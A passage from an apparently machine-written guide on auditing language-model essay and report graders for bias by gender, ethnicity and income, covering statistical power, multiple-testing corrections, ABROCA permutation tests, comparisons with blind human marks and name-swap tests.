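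| 20 or more hours of paid work a week | Those who can't find work, or who care for relatives | Those who work by choice |

Free-meal records need the most care, because their meaning has just changed in England. Previously, a family on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, qualified if it earned £7,400 a year or less. According to the Department for Education's *Free school meals expansion grant* (2026), all children in Universal Credit households qualify from the 2026–27 school year. The official guidance *Free school meals* keeps the £7,400 limit for "targeted" free meals, which determine schools' disadvantage funding. Chantler-Hicks reports in *Income data to replace free school meals as trigger for disadvantage funding* that the department expects the wider rule to add more than 500,000 pupils. A university that doesn't record which kind of free meals students received will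 be comparing two different groups once students from the wider scheme arrive.

Chantler-Hicks also cites research showing that many entitled families never register. The American measure mostly overcounts poor pupils instead. In *Free and reduced-price meal eligibility does not measure student poverty*, Fazlul, Koedel and Parsons found eligibility rates far above what the income limits imply, partly because some schools now give every pupil free meals and no longer collect household incomes. The Data Quality Campaign's *Toward a Better Measure* (2022) describes identifying pupils from public-assistance records instead, which reflects household income more accurately.

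An inaccurate proxy for group membership makes the gap measured in an audit smaller than the real one. Suppose a grader takes five marks off low-income students, who make up 40% of students from deprived areas and 15% of the rest. The average loss then differs between the areas by only 5 × (0.40 − 0.15), or 1.25 marks. An auditor who finds a small gap by postcode therefore can't assume that the gap by income is equally small.

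The best proxy is usually the one closest to the suspected cause. Carú and Calderón used a threshold of 20 hours of paid work a week, following criteria from Chile's social development ministry, and 19 of the 55 students met it. Working hours suit an at-risk model based on clicks, because students with jobs have less time to spend online. For a grader that may penalise unfamiliarity with academic writing, first-generation status is probably closer to the cause.

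### How large a gap a course can detect

Suppose women on the design course average 62 on a solo report and men average 66, with a standard deviation of 10 marks. The effect size is the size of this gap, which is four marks, or 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if only luck separated the groups. With 20 women and 100 men it is about 0.10, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. Here it runs from 0.8 marks in the women's favour to 8.8 in the men's, so there could be no gap or a very serious one.

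Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ students, the smallest gap that a test at the 5% level will detect with 80% power is roughly:

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂)

The smallest detectable gap between two groups, in standard deviations, is about 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for a 5% significance level) and 0.84 (for 80% power). The Chilean course had 23 women and 32 men, so the smallest detectable gap between them is about 0.77. Cohen's rule of thumb counts 0.8 as a large effect. For the six Indigenous students against the other 49, the smallest detectable gap is about 1.2.

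On the design course, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 0.69 standard deviations, or about seven marks. The test would miss a true gap of four marks more often than not, because its power to detect one is only 37%. Recruiting another 100 men would lower the limit only from 6.9 marks to 6.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 20 women. If only 60% of each group answers a self-report form, the limit rises to nearly nine marks.

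Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. On this course a gap must reach 4.8 marks to be significant, so if the true gap is two marks, any significant result in the right direction will be more than twice its true size.

### Correcting for many tests

Auditing three systems for bias on four attributes takes 12 tests. If there is no bias and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

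The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any corrected value that falls below the one before it to match. Both limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but Holm's method detects at least as much, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank, with the smallest ranked first. Then, working down from the largest, it lowers any corrected value that exceeds the one after it to match.

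The choice can decide the result. Carú and Calderón report p-values of 0.032, 0.038 and 0.041 for their three main comparisons, and the corrections give:

| Comparison | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, by gender | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.041 |
| Feedback, by working hours | 0.038 | 0.114 | 0.096 | 0.041 |
| Feedback, by Indigenous identity | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.096 | 0.041 |

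None of the three is significant at 5% with Holm's method, which Carú and Calderón used, but all three are with Benjamini-Hochberg. A department that only wants to know where to look more closely can reasonably use Benjamini-Hochberg, but it should use Holm before withdrawing a system or publicly calling it biased. Either way, it has to choose the method and list the tests before it sees the results.

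### Testing ABROCA by shuffling

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, needs its own test because it can't be negative, so chance differences between the curves only increase it. Borchers and Baker simulated models that were equally good for two groups, with a true AUC of 0.8 in each, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases (students not included in the training data), 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. At 100 cases, even the bottom of the 95% range was 0.03. An auditor who expected an unbiased model to score near zero would find bias almost every time. The chance values were even higher when the groups or outcomes were uneven.

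These chance values did not fit any of the four standard distributions Borchers tested, so an auditor can't use those distributions to look up how unusual a given ABROCA is. He compared the normal, t, F and Weibull distributions with 5,000 simulated values from balanced data and 5,000 from data split 90/10 by both group and outcome. The Weibull, a flexible curve for skewed data, came closest, but on balanced data its cumulative percentages were still up to nine points off. It fitted worst at the extremes, where accuracy matters most for a significance test.

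He therefore recommends a permutation test, which builds the chance distribution from the audit's own data:

1. Compute ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the students, leaving each student's predicted risk and outcome alone.
3. Compute ABROCA again for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle a few thousand times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled results that exceed the real one.

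If the groups fail at different rates, it is safer to shuffle the group labels separately among students who failed and students who passed. Each shuffled group then keeps its real number of failures, so it has the right amount of noise.

Borchers estimated the test's power by running it many times on simulated data with a known difference between the groups' AUCs, from 0.02 to 0.20, and counting how often p fell below 0.05. With 1,000 test cases, half in each group, power reached 80% only for differences of 0.10 or more. For a difference of 0.05, it was well below 80% even with 2,000 cases. He then fixed the AUCs at 0.8 and 0.7 and made the data uneven. With a 90/10 split by group, by outcome or by both, power was still low at 2,000 cases.

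Developers typically hold back 20% of their data for testing, so 1,000 test cases require data from 5,000 students. The design course would have 24 test cases, about four of them women. If the model was trained elsewhere or on earlier years, all 120 current students can serve as test cases, but that is still far too few. Borchers's figures are a rough guide because they come from simple simulated data with a single predictor, while real records have missing values and other complications.

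Other measures are also unreliable in small groups. Choi and colleagues simulated classifiers that made errors equally often in both groups. In one set-up with 1,000 students, ten of them in the smaller group, the middle 90% of the differences in false-positive rate ran from −0.12 to +0.19. When both groups had a true AUC of 0.9 and one student in ten had the outcome, the same range for differences in AUC was −0.34 to +0.12. The small group's AUC then depended on how the model ranked a single student, and chance could make the model look much worse for that group but only a little better. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) describe a related distortion that comes from counting whole students. A rate based on four students, for example, can only change in steps of 25 percentage points.

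### What a small course can do

The simplest remedy is to pool data from several years. Three years of the design course include 60 women and 300 men, which lowers the smallest detectable gap from seven marks to four. The software, criteria and group definitions must be the same in every year, or the average won't describe any system that was actually used. With an automated grader, the department may not have to wait for more data, because it can run the current version on stored reports from earlier years, provided the developer did not train it on them. For very small groups, Baker and Hawn suggest combining data from several universities, and Borchers reaches the same conclusion from his simulations.

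Paired designs can detect smaller gaps with the same number of students because they remove differences in the quality of the work. If people mark the reports blind, the auditor can compare the software's error, its mark minus theirs, between women and men. If those errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks instead of 10, the detectable gap on the design course falls from 6.9 marks to 3.4. Marking each report under two names, one from each group, can reduce the detectable gap further because every report provides a mark for both groups. With 120 reports and a standard deviation of 3 marks in the differences between paired marks, an auditor could detect an average difference of about 0.8 marks. This test detects only a reaction to the name, so it would miss a grader that penalises a style of writing.

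Whatever the design, the audit should report confidence intervals. Choi and colleagues, for example, used records of 3,630 university students to train a model to predict graduation. Among students in the test data who dropped out, the model had wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of the women and 61.6% of the men. The gap is 6.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.8 to 15.3 by Newcombe's method for two proportions. The gap isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the model is fair, because the data are also compatible with a model that misses 15 more of every 100 women who drop out than of every 100 men.

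They recommend bootstrapping for AUC, which isn't a proportion. The computer draws students at random from the data, with repeats, and recomputes the gap. It does this thousands of times to show how much the gap varies. Their interval for the AUC gap was −0.004 to 0.069. Each draw contained 3,630 students, but the test set held only about 1,090, so the interval is probably too narrow for the test result. They also suggest bootstrapping when a department can't collect more data. It shows the uncertainty in a moderately small group, but with six students it only redraws the same six results, and the interval tends to be too narrow.

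A department that wants to show that a grader treats groups alike needs a stricter test than finding no significant gap. It should decide in advance on the smallest gap that matters, say two marks, and call the groups comparable only if the whole interval around the estimated gap lies within two marks of zero. On the design course the interval extends nearly five marks either side of the estimate, so one year of data can't meet this test. Even if the observed gap were zero, meeting it would take data on about 115 women, or nearly six years of students. Until then, the department should report the audit as inconclusive.

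### Combined attributes

Bias can also affect students who belong to a particular combination of groups. Baker and Hawn point out that Black women may fare differently from both Black men and other women, which separate checks by race and gender could miss. But each added attribute splits students into smaller groups. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study of bias that had 831 White students but only four Native American students, before any division by gender.

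If the Chilean course's six Indigenous students included three women, an audit comparing those three with the other 52 students could detect only a gap of at least about 1.7 standard deviations. To test whether Indigenous women lose more than the separate effects of being Indigenous and being a woman would predict, the auditor must compare four groups, and the smallest detectable effect rises to about 2.4 standard deviations, which is larger than any plausible bias in marking. For three students, it makes more sense to mix their reports into a larger batch and have two people check the software's marks and comments blind. These reviewers can correct a bad mark, but finding a pattern would take data from many more courses.

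## Comparing automated marks with human marks

To check an automated grader for bias, the auditor has two people mark a sample of student work blind and measures how closely they agree. The auditor then compares the software's marks with theirs for each group of students.

### Drawing and marking the sample

If every student on the design course writes a solo report, double marking all 120 takes 240 readings. Marking the reports of all 20 women and only 40 of the men halves the work and loses little precision. If the software's errors have a standard deviation of five marks, the smallest detectable difference in average error between women and men rises from 3.4 marks to 3.8. The auditor should pick the 40 men at random and not by the software's marks. Reports with unusually low software marks include many that the software under-marked by chance, so sampling them would make the software's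 marking look harsher than it is.

Blind markers see neither the student's name nor the software's mark. Hiding the software's mark matters because people tend to accept a mark that looks reasonable. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Academic Assessment* (Carú and Calderón, 2026) describes a check in which the instructor could see the software's marks. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet marked the work of 60 students on an industrial engineering programme in Chile, and the instructor then reviewed its marks. The instructor corrected two of the 480 marks, which the paper presents as 99.5% accuracy. But an instructor who accepts a 68 might have given the same work 62 or 74 without seeing the software's mark. The paper also compares the gender balance of its two groups of students but reports no marks by gender.

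Each grader should get a mix of students from every group. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, 2026) studied a computer vision exam at a Saudi university, where ten fixed pairs of graders marked the code of 570 students. The average difference between the two graders' marks ranged from 0.85 out of 35 in the most consistent pair to 3.55 in the least consistent. If the least consistent pair had marked most of the women's exams, the women's reference marks would have been much noisier than the men's.

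The auditor needs the two markers' separate marks before they discuss any disagreements, because the differences between those marks are the only evidence of how noisy the reference mark is.

### How far the markers agree

On the computer vision exam, two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average, while the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of their marks by 1.64. This comparison favours the model, because averaging two graders' marks cancels part of their noise. If graders are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a third human would differ from the average of the first two by about 2.26 marks, which is still more than Gemini's 1.64.

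Habibullah and colleagues also use a stricter test. With M for the software's mark and G₁ and G₂ for the two human marks, they compute for each student:

d = ½ × (|M − G₁| + |M − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

If d averages below zero, the software disagrees with the graders less than they disagree with each other. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average was −0.54 marks (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.36). The paper describes a model that passes as "more reliable, not more correct", because the test doesn't show that the graders were right.

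Testing companies usually report agreement as a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) ÷ (the same average when marks are paired at random)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One check listed in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* is to compare the QWK between two humans with the QWK between human and machine, separately for each group. Suppose two humans agree at 0.8 on both men's and women's reports, but the software agrees with them at 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women. The software's marks are then less dependable for women, even if its average error is zero in both groups.

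Agreement between human markers varies too much to be assumed. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory units in British psychology degrees. Even when human markers agree well with each other, software may not agree with them. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers. Some of the questions that people found easiest to score were the hardest for the models.

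### Comparing the groups

The auditor now compares the software's average error for women and men, and then calculates the conditional gap.

Current models still squeeze marks towards the middle, so the audit needs both numbers. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On average, the models' combined marks were 11.6 too high for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 too low for work with a first-class mark of 70 or more. When the human marks for two assignments were ten apart, the models' marks were only 2.5 to 3 apart. At that rate, a six-mark lead for women in the human marks would shrink to less than two, and the software would look more even-handed than the human markers if the audit reported only the raw gap. Averaging the three models didn't help, because they made the same error.

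Errors can also follow patterns other than squeezing. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), they were most common on middling answers, which mix right and wrong elements. The auditor should therefore plot the error against the human mark for each group before fitting one straight line to all groups together.

The software's overall severity varies as well. The three models in the British study marked 0.8 to 4.2 marks lower than people on average, depending on the model and the university. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper that found the opposite. An error that is the same for every student is not a bias between groups, though it can move students in any group across a grade boundary.

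The results of a comparison apply only to the model, instructions and assignment tested. Habibullah and colleagues added three sentences to the grading instructions, telling the model to be harsh and never to give partial credit for a task that doesn't run correctly. On the computer vision exam, this raised the average error of 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to at least eight marks out of 35. Some gave nearly every student zero. On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the same sentences made seven of the 17 more accurate, because those models had been too generous. A lecturer who edits the instructions during term needs to repeat the comparison. Earlier submissions in the same chat can also affect a mark, so *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate software engineering courses, recommends grading each submission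 in a separate session.

### An audit of an engineering course in Chile

The most direct evidence from engineering is Carú and Calderón's audit of an Information Systems course with 55 industrial engineering students. They had tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, on 1,240 past tasks graded by experienced instructors. The tuned model graded each student on the Chilean scale, from 1.0 to 7.0, and wrote up to 150 words of feedback. It never received the students' gender, ethnicity or working hours.

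The 23 women averaged 5.82, which was 12% below the 32 men's average of 6.61. Two instructors then rated the software's feedback from 1 to 5, without knowing the students' identities or grades. Feedback to the six Indigenous students averaged 2.9 for how closely it followed the marking criteria, compared with 3.8 for the other 49 students. It also contained 37% fewer technical terms and twice as many generic phrases. The 19 students who worked at least 20 hours a week got less technical feedback than the rest.

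To check the software's accuracy, two instructors marked 124 other tasks blind and agreed on a grade for each. The software's grades correlated with theirs at 0.86 and differed from them by 0.42 points on average. This is respectable for a grader of this kind, but the paper doesn't break the figures down by gender.

Of the 42 students who answered an opinion survey, 79% doubted that the system was objective, 62% found its comments vague, and 45% thought it preferred a "neutral technical Spanish". 76% wanted to see the criteria or be able to appeal to an instructor. One student had used terms from Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche, and felt that the system ignored them as if they were mistakes. The conference abstract by Carú and Calderón adds that 68% of women and 83% of Indigenous students distrusted the system's objectivity. If the 68% and the 79% measure the same thing, men distrusted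 it more than women did. An auditor can follow up the specific complaints in the survey, but students who see only their own grades can't tell whether another group gets higher grades for the same work.

### Recalculating the results

The paper's statistics don't fit together. Cohen's d and the t statistic both follow from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes, so a reader can recompute them:

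| Comparison | Averages in the paper | Reported | Implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, women and men | 5.82 and 6.61 | d = 0.48, t = 2.17 | d = 0.91, t = 3.34 |
| Feedback, 20+ hours of work and fewer | 0.14 and 0.22 | d = 0.51, t = 2.22 | d = 1.25, t = 4.41 |

For the grades, the standard deviations of 0.91 and 0.83 pool to 0.86, so the gap of 0.79 gives a d of 0.91. The reported figures are also inconsistent with each other, since a t of 2.17 with groups of this size implies a d of 0.59.

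The feedback row also reports averages of 0.14 and 0.22 on a scale that starts at 1. They may be proportions of technical terms, because a chart in the appendix labels the comparison "technical specificity", while the table labels it "rubric alignment". The row's t and p-value (0.038 against 0.032) are both larger than those in the grades row, which is impossible when both tests have 53 degrees of freedom. The result for Indigenous students is more consistent, as the test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.05, close to the reported 0.041. But the conference abstract gives a d of 0.53 for this comparison, and the averages imply about 1.0.

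Not all of these errors weaken the findings. If the averages and standard deviations for grades are right, the difference between women and men has a p-value of about 0.0015 and is still clearly significant after correcting for three tests. If the reported t is right, the difference is not significant after that correction. Finding out which figures are wrong would require the original data.

The corrected p-values that the paper labels as Holm values are Bonferroni values, though none of the three results is significant by either method. Correcting for three tests is also too lenient, because the auditors had a grade, a feedback length and four ratings of the feedback for each student, which allows 18 comparisons across three attributes. The main table contains three of these, using grades for gender but feedback for the other two attributes, so a reader can't tell whether Indigenous students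 or students with jobs got lower grades. Carú and Calderón tested one attribute at a time and give no result for any combination, such as women who work long hours, although they call the audit intersectional.

Only the software graded the 55 students' work, which is a more basic gap in the audit that no recalculation can fill. The two instructors rated the feedback, and the 124 tasks they marked came from other students. The women's lower average could therefore come from the software, from differences in the work, or from both.

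On the 124 tasks, the software's grades differed from human marks by 0.42 points on average. Suppose the same was true for the 55 students, for women and men alike. These differences could create a gap of at most 0.84 points, and only if the software marked every woman lower and every man higher than a human would. They are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.79 points. Instructors would probably have produced some of it too, fairly or unfairly.

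Carú and Calderón think the cause is a preference for one style of writing. Their instructions told the model not to reward "narrative digressions", and under the criteria, answers that argued through narrative or used cultural analogies scored zero out of two for structure. Of the high-scoring answers in the training data, 78% had a concise technical style. This explanation is plausible, and publishing the full instructions was good practice because it lets others test it. But the paper doesn't give the share of low-scoring answers that had the same style, and nobody measured whether the women in this class wrote more narratively than the men.

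A little more work would have answered most of this. If the two instructors had also marked the 55 submissions blind, the auditors could have compared the software's errors for women and men. With errors of the size found on the 124 tasks, they could reliably have detected a bias of about 0.4 points, or half the observed gap. The university could also have looked up the gender of the students who wrote the 124 tasks. These tasks already had blind marks, so the auditors could then have tested for a bias of roughly 0.3 points without any new marking. To test the explanation about style, the auditors could have removed the instruction about narrative, run the grader again on the same 55 submissions, and checked whether the gap shrank.

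### Larger comparisons of essays and short answers

Studies of essay scoring have far more students, though most of them are schoolchildren or people taking language tests. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o score about 5,200 argumentative essays by American pupils on a scale from 1 to 6. The differences between groups in its scores, as Cohen's d, were:

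| Groups compared | d |
|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 0.08 |
| English learners and other pupils | 0.34 |
| Economically disadvantaged and other pupils | 0.38 |
| Black and Asian or Pacific Islander pupils | 0.71 |

Burleigh and colleagues conclude that bias was minimal, since only the last figure exceeds their threshold of 0.5 and the human scores followed the same pattern. But these raw gaps can't show bias or rule it out. The researchers suggest comparing Black and Asian pupils whose essays are equally good. They also compared GPT-4o's average with the human average within each group and found differences they describe as small or negligible. A standardised mean difference of 0.2 is small by Cohen's rule of thumb, but it is twice the limit of 0.10 that testing companies use.

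Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, comes closer to comparing essays of equal quality. Gayed used Gemma 3, an open model tuned on 480 other essays, to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for university admission. The set had 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed then compared the scores of essays that human raters had put in the same band. Essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the middle band and 0.30 in the high band, on a scale that ends at 5. The model placed 86% of German speakers' high-band essays in the high band, but only 52% of Japanese speakers'.

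The amount of training data for each language doesn't explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays, 56 and 52, but the model scored Korean speakers' essays below the average for their band and Spanish speakers' above it.

Gayed doesn't treat the gap as proof of bias, because the bands are wide. The public data don't include the raters' exact scores, and the high band runs from 4.0 to 5.0. If the European group's high-band essays averaged 4.5 and the East Asian group's 4.2, the software would be right to score them differently. Each group's shares in the three bands allow a rough estimate of this effect. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the human scores of the two groups would differ by about 0.1 points inside the middle band and by almost nothing inside the low one. Noise in the human scores could add about another 0.1 if it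 makes up a fifth of their variation. Together these would explain about half of the gap in the low and middle bands, so some bias seems likely. The exact human scores, which the test's owner holds, would settle whether the software is biased.

Results for other groups are mixed. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that a traditional essay scorer and language models both differed from human scores for pupils learning English, and that the overall gaps were larger for the traditional scorer. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models on a French language exam with three measures, including the difference in model scores between groups with equal human scores, and found no gender bias. Small differences by language of use appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly, where noise in the human marks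 is most likely to look like bias.

In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) checked an essay scorer for differences by gender, ethnicity and English-learner status. Corsi and colleagues cite this study and a later one as evidence that models can infer such characteristics from the writing, and that biases are largest when the models infer them correctly.

The direction of a bias can also change from one system to the next. The Hechinger Report describes research by ETS, the company behind TOEFL, that found GPT-4o biased against Asian American students. In a 2012 study, ETS's older scoring system, e-rater, tended to give test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did. A department that changes its automated grader therefore can't rely on its audit of the old one.

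### Programming and engineering tasks

There is much more research on how accurately software marks programming than on whether it marks groups of students equally, and the accuracy results vary widely. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a trial with 191 students that found no significant correlation between software and human scores, and a study of several courses that found a high one. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), scores from two open models had a correlation of about 0.48 with human scores on programming and almost none on mathematics. The mathematics correlation was probably low because both models marked generously, giving most answers nearly full marks, which left little variation to correlate. *Assessing the Impact of Generative AI in Developing and Using Grading Rubrics* (2025) compared three chatbots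 with expert graders on only four engineering assignments.

Habibullah and colleagues have the strongest evidence on accuracy. Besides testing Gemini, they tuned five small open models on about 3,900 examples of human grading from their two exams. All five then did at least as well as a human grader on students left out of the training. But they collected no demographic data, and the study of graduate software engineering courses leaves gender to future work.

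Exams with two sets of human marks could fill this gap without any re-marking. If a fifth of the 570 computer vision students were women and the university supplied their gender in coded form, an auditor could detect a difference between women and men of about 0.6 marks out of 35 in Gemini's average error. However, code with a reference solution is easier to mark than a design report, so equal treatment on such an exam would be weak evidence of equal treatment on reports.

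### When the human marks are biased

All these comparisons treat human marks as the standard, but human markers can be biased too. If the design lecturers take three marks off for second-language English, software that copies their marking will show a conditional gap of zero. Software that marked only the engineering, as the criteria require, would show a conditional gap of three marks in favour of second-language writers. An auditor who overlooked this would wrongly report the fairer software as biased.

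*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) warns against treating human scores as a gold standard but still considers it useful to compare automated and human scores by group. That seems right, provided the auditor is clear about what the comparison measures. It shows a department that is thinking of replacing its markers with software whether any group will do worse after the change. It does not show whether the old marking was fair, but the department has several partial checks for that.

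The simplest approach is to use more markers. This averages out individual quirks, such as one lecturer's dislike of bullet points, but not a prejudice the markers share. If both markers take off three marks for second-language English, their average will also be three marks too low. Markers from another department or university are less likely to have the same habits, so the auditor can compare their average marks for each student group with those of the usual staff.

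Anonymous marking stops markers reacting to a student's name, but they still see the writing, and on a small course a lecturer may recognise a project from the workshop. To test whether the English itself lowers marks, an editor could correct the language in a sample of second-language reports without changing the engineering. For each report, half of a new set of markers would get the original and half the corrected version. If the corrected versions score three marks higher, the reference marks depend on something outside the criteria. In Chile, a narrative tone also lowered marks under the instructors' own criteria. Blind marking of the 55 submissions under those criteria would have shown what the software added, but not whether the criteria were fair.

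An auditor can also use other marks from the same course. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests testing for differential item functioning, first on the human scores and then on the machine scores. This test compares groups on one task among students who did equally well on the rest of the assessment. On the design course, the auditor could compare the report marks of women and men who had the same results in their calculation exams. A gap in the human marks would be a reason to look at the reports again, though some students are better at reports than at exams. A gap only in the software's marks would suggest that the software caused it.

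Finally, the department can compare the marks with later results. If women and men with 65 on the design report do equally well in the final-year project, the mark probably meant the same for both. If the women do better, the mark may have undervalued their work. But as with the conditional gap, noise in the marks can produce this pattern when women's work is better on average. The later result must come from different markers and a different kind of task, or it may repeat the same bias. Students who failed the design course, or left because of their marks, will have no later result to compare.

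## Testing a language-model grader with the same work under different names

A name-swap test has a grader mark the same work under different names or group labels. Suppose a design report averages 71 with James on the cover and 68 with Emily. The quality of the work can't explain the gap, because the two copies are identical apart from the name. Comparing real students' marks can't isolate the effect of the name as well, because women's and men's reports also differ in content and wording, and the reference marks used to adjust for quality are noisy. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) audits chatbots' advice in the same way, changing only the description of the person asking. It uses eight descriptions, which vary by age, gender and nationality.

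This test can show whether a cue causes unfair grading, but only for cues that an auditor can edit. The Chilean grader received no gender or ethnicity labels, so its auditors would have learned more by rewriting the style of the work than by swapping labels.

### Running the test

1. Choose real reports from across the mark range, including some near the pass mark.
2. Make copies of each report that differ in one cue, such as the name on the cover.
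3. Send every copy to the grader several times, each time in a new session.
4. Keep the model version, the instructions and the settings the same throughout.
5. Average the marks for each copy, then subtract one average from the other for each report.
6. Report the mean of these differences with a confidence interval.

Choosing the names takes the most care, because a name can suggest age and class as well as gender or ethnicity. For *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, Baldwin started with 4,250 first names from American mortgage records. He kept women's names that belonged to one race at least 90% of the time, then took the five most distinctive for White women and for Black women. He left men out because too few men's names were distinctively Black. When Baldwin asked GPT-4 about the names, it described Linda and Susan as most popular in the mid-20th century,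 so some of the White names may also have suggested an older student. Using several names per group makes the result depend less on any one of them. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, used four names per gender for each of four racial groups. It also varied the author's university independently of the name, so that the effects of name and university could be measured separately.

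Any change in wording can affect a mark, so the auditor also needs a control. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), which tests search systems, also swaps names within the same group and ordinary words, such as "dedicated" for "committed". If changing Emily to Sarah affects marks as much as changing Emily to James, gender is probably not the reason. A copy with no name is a poor control. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found that documents with a person's name in the file name scored higher than the same documents without one.

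### An invented example

Suppose a grader marks eight design reports five times under each of two names. These average marks are made up:

| Report | James | Emily | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 47.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 55.2 | 55.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 56.8 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 64.4 | 64.6 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 67.2 | 65.2 | −2.0 |
| 7 | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 |
| 8 | 78.0 | 76.8 | −1.2 |

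The mean difference is −1.0 marks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.91. With eight pairs, the 95% confidence interval is:

−1.0 ± 2.36 × 0.91 ÷ √8, or −1.8 to −0.2

On these reports, the grader gives about one mark less when the name is Emily. If the same marks had come from 16 different reports, eight by women and eight by men, the interval would have extended about ten marks either side of the estimate, too wide to detect this difference.

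Repeated runs and extra reports reduce different kinds of uncertainty. If marks for the same copy vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one mark, the difference between single runs of two copies has a standard deviation of 1.4 marks from this variation alone. Averaging five runs of each copy reduces that to 0.6. But a name may lower the mark on one report and raise it on another, so estimating its average effect requires testing more reports.

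### Names and stated groups

In the best-known early tests, Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave ChatGPT identical pieces of student writing with different descriptions of the student. *BAIS* (Mishra, 2023) reprints their abstract and summarises the results. Stating the student's race raised scores above those for a control prompt, but scores for "Black" and "White" did not differ significantly. The gaps were larger between students described as low-income or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools. *Racist or just biased?* (Mishra, 2024) describes an early test of this kind in which the word "Black" raised ChatGPT 3.5's scores, while "attended an inner-city school" lowered them. Mishra suspects that OpenAI had trained the model not to react to explicit mentions of race.

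Warr and her colleagues call this implicit racial bias. It could equally be class bias, since "low-income" and "inner-city" are associated with both race and class, and the study's design can't separate the two. The penalty is a problem either way for an audit that includes socio-economic status.

Alongside his analysis of short-answer scoring, Hardy had ChatGPT rate the spelling and grammar of a third-grader's story about astronauts from 0 to 2. It gave 1 when the prompt described the writer as a "White" student and 0 when it said "Black". Hardy ran each version once, on 1 May 2024, and presents the result only as a demonstration of how easily bias can appear. Two runs of the same prompt might also have given a 1 and a 0, so this pair of scores can't be used to measure the effect of the label.

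Baldwin's experiment is much larger, though it tests the choice of a prize-winner rather than marking. In 2,000 prompts, a teacher asked which of two students with equal totals on a maths test should get an award. Only the first names suggested race, and Baldwin gave each set of answers to each student equally often. When GPT-3.5 made a choice, it picked the student with the Black name 66.5% of the time. GPT-4 made a choice in only 567 of the 2,000 prompts, and picked the student with the Black name in 51.3% of those. That is not significantly different from half, but with so few choices, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 55%.

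The most recent evidence is Popov's. In October 2026 he asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. The file name said the document was from Sergey, from Chen or from an AI model, or gave no source. He registered the hypotheses in advance and ran every combination 152 times in separate conversations, 10,944 calls in all. This table gives the score under "Chen" minus the score under "Sergey":

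| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching-certificate assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Answer to an economics exam question | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

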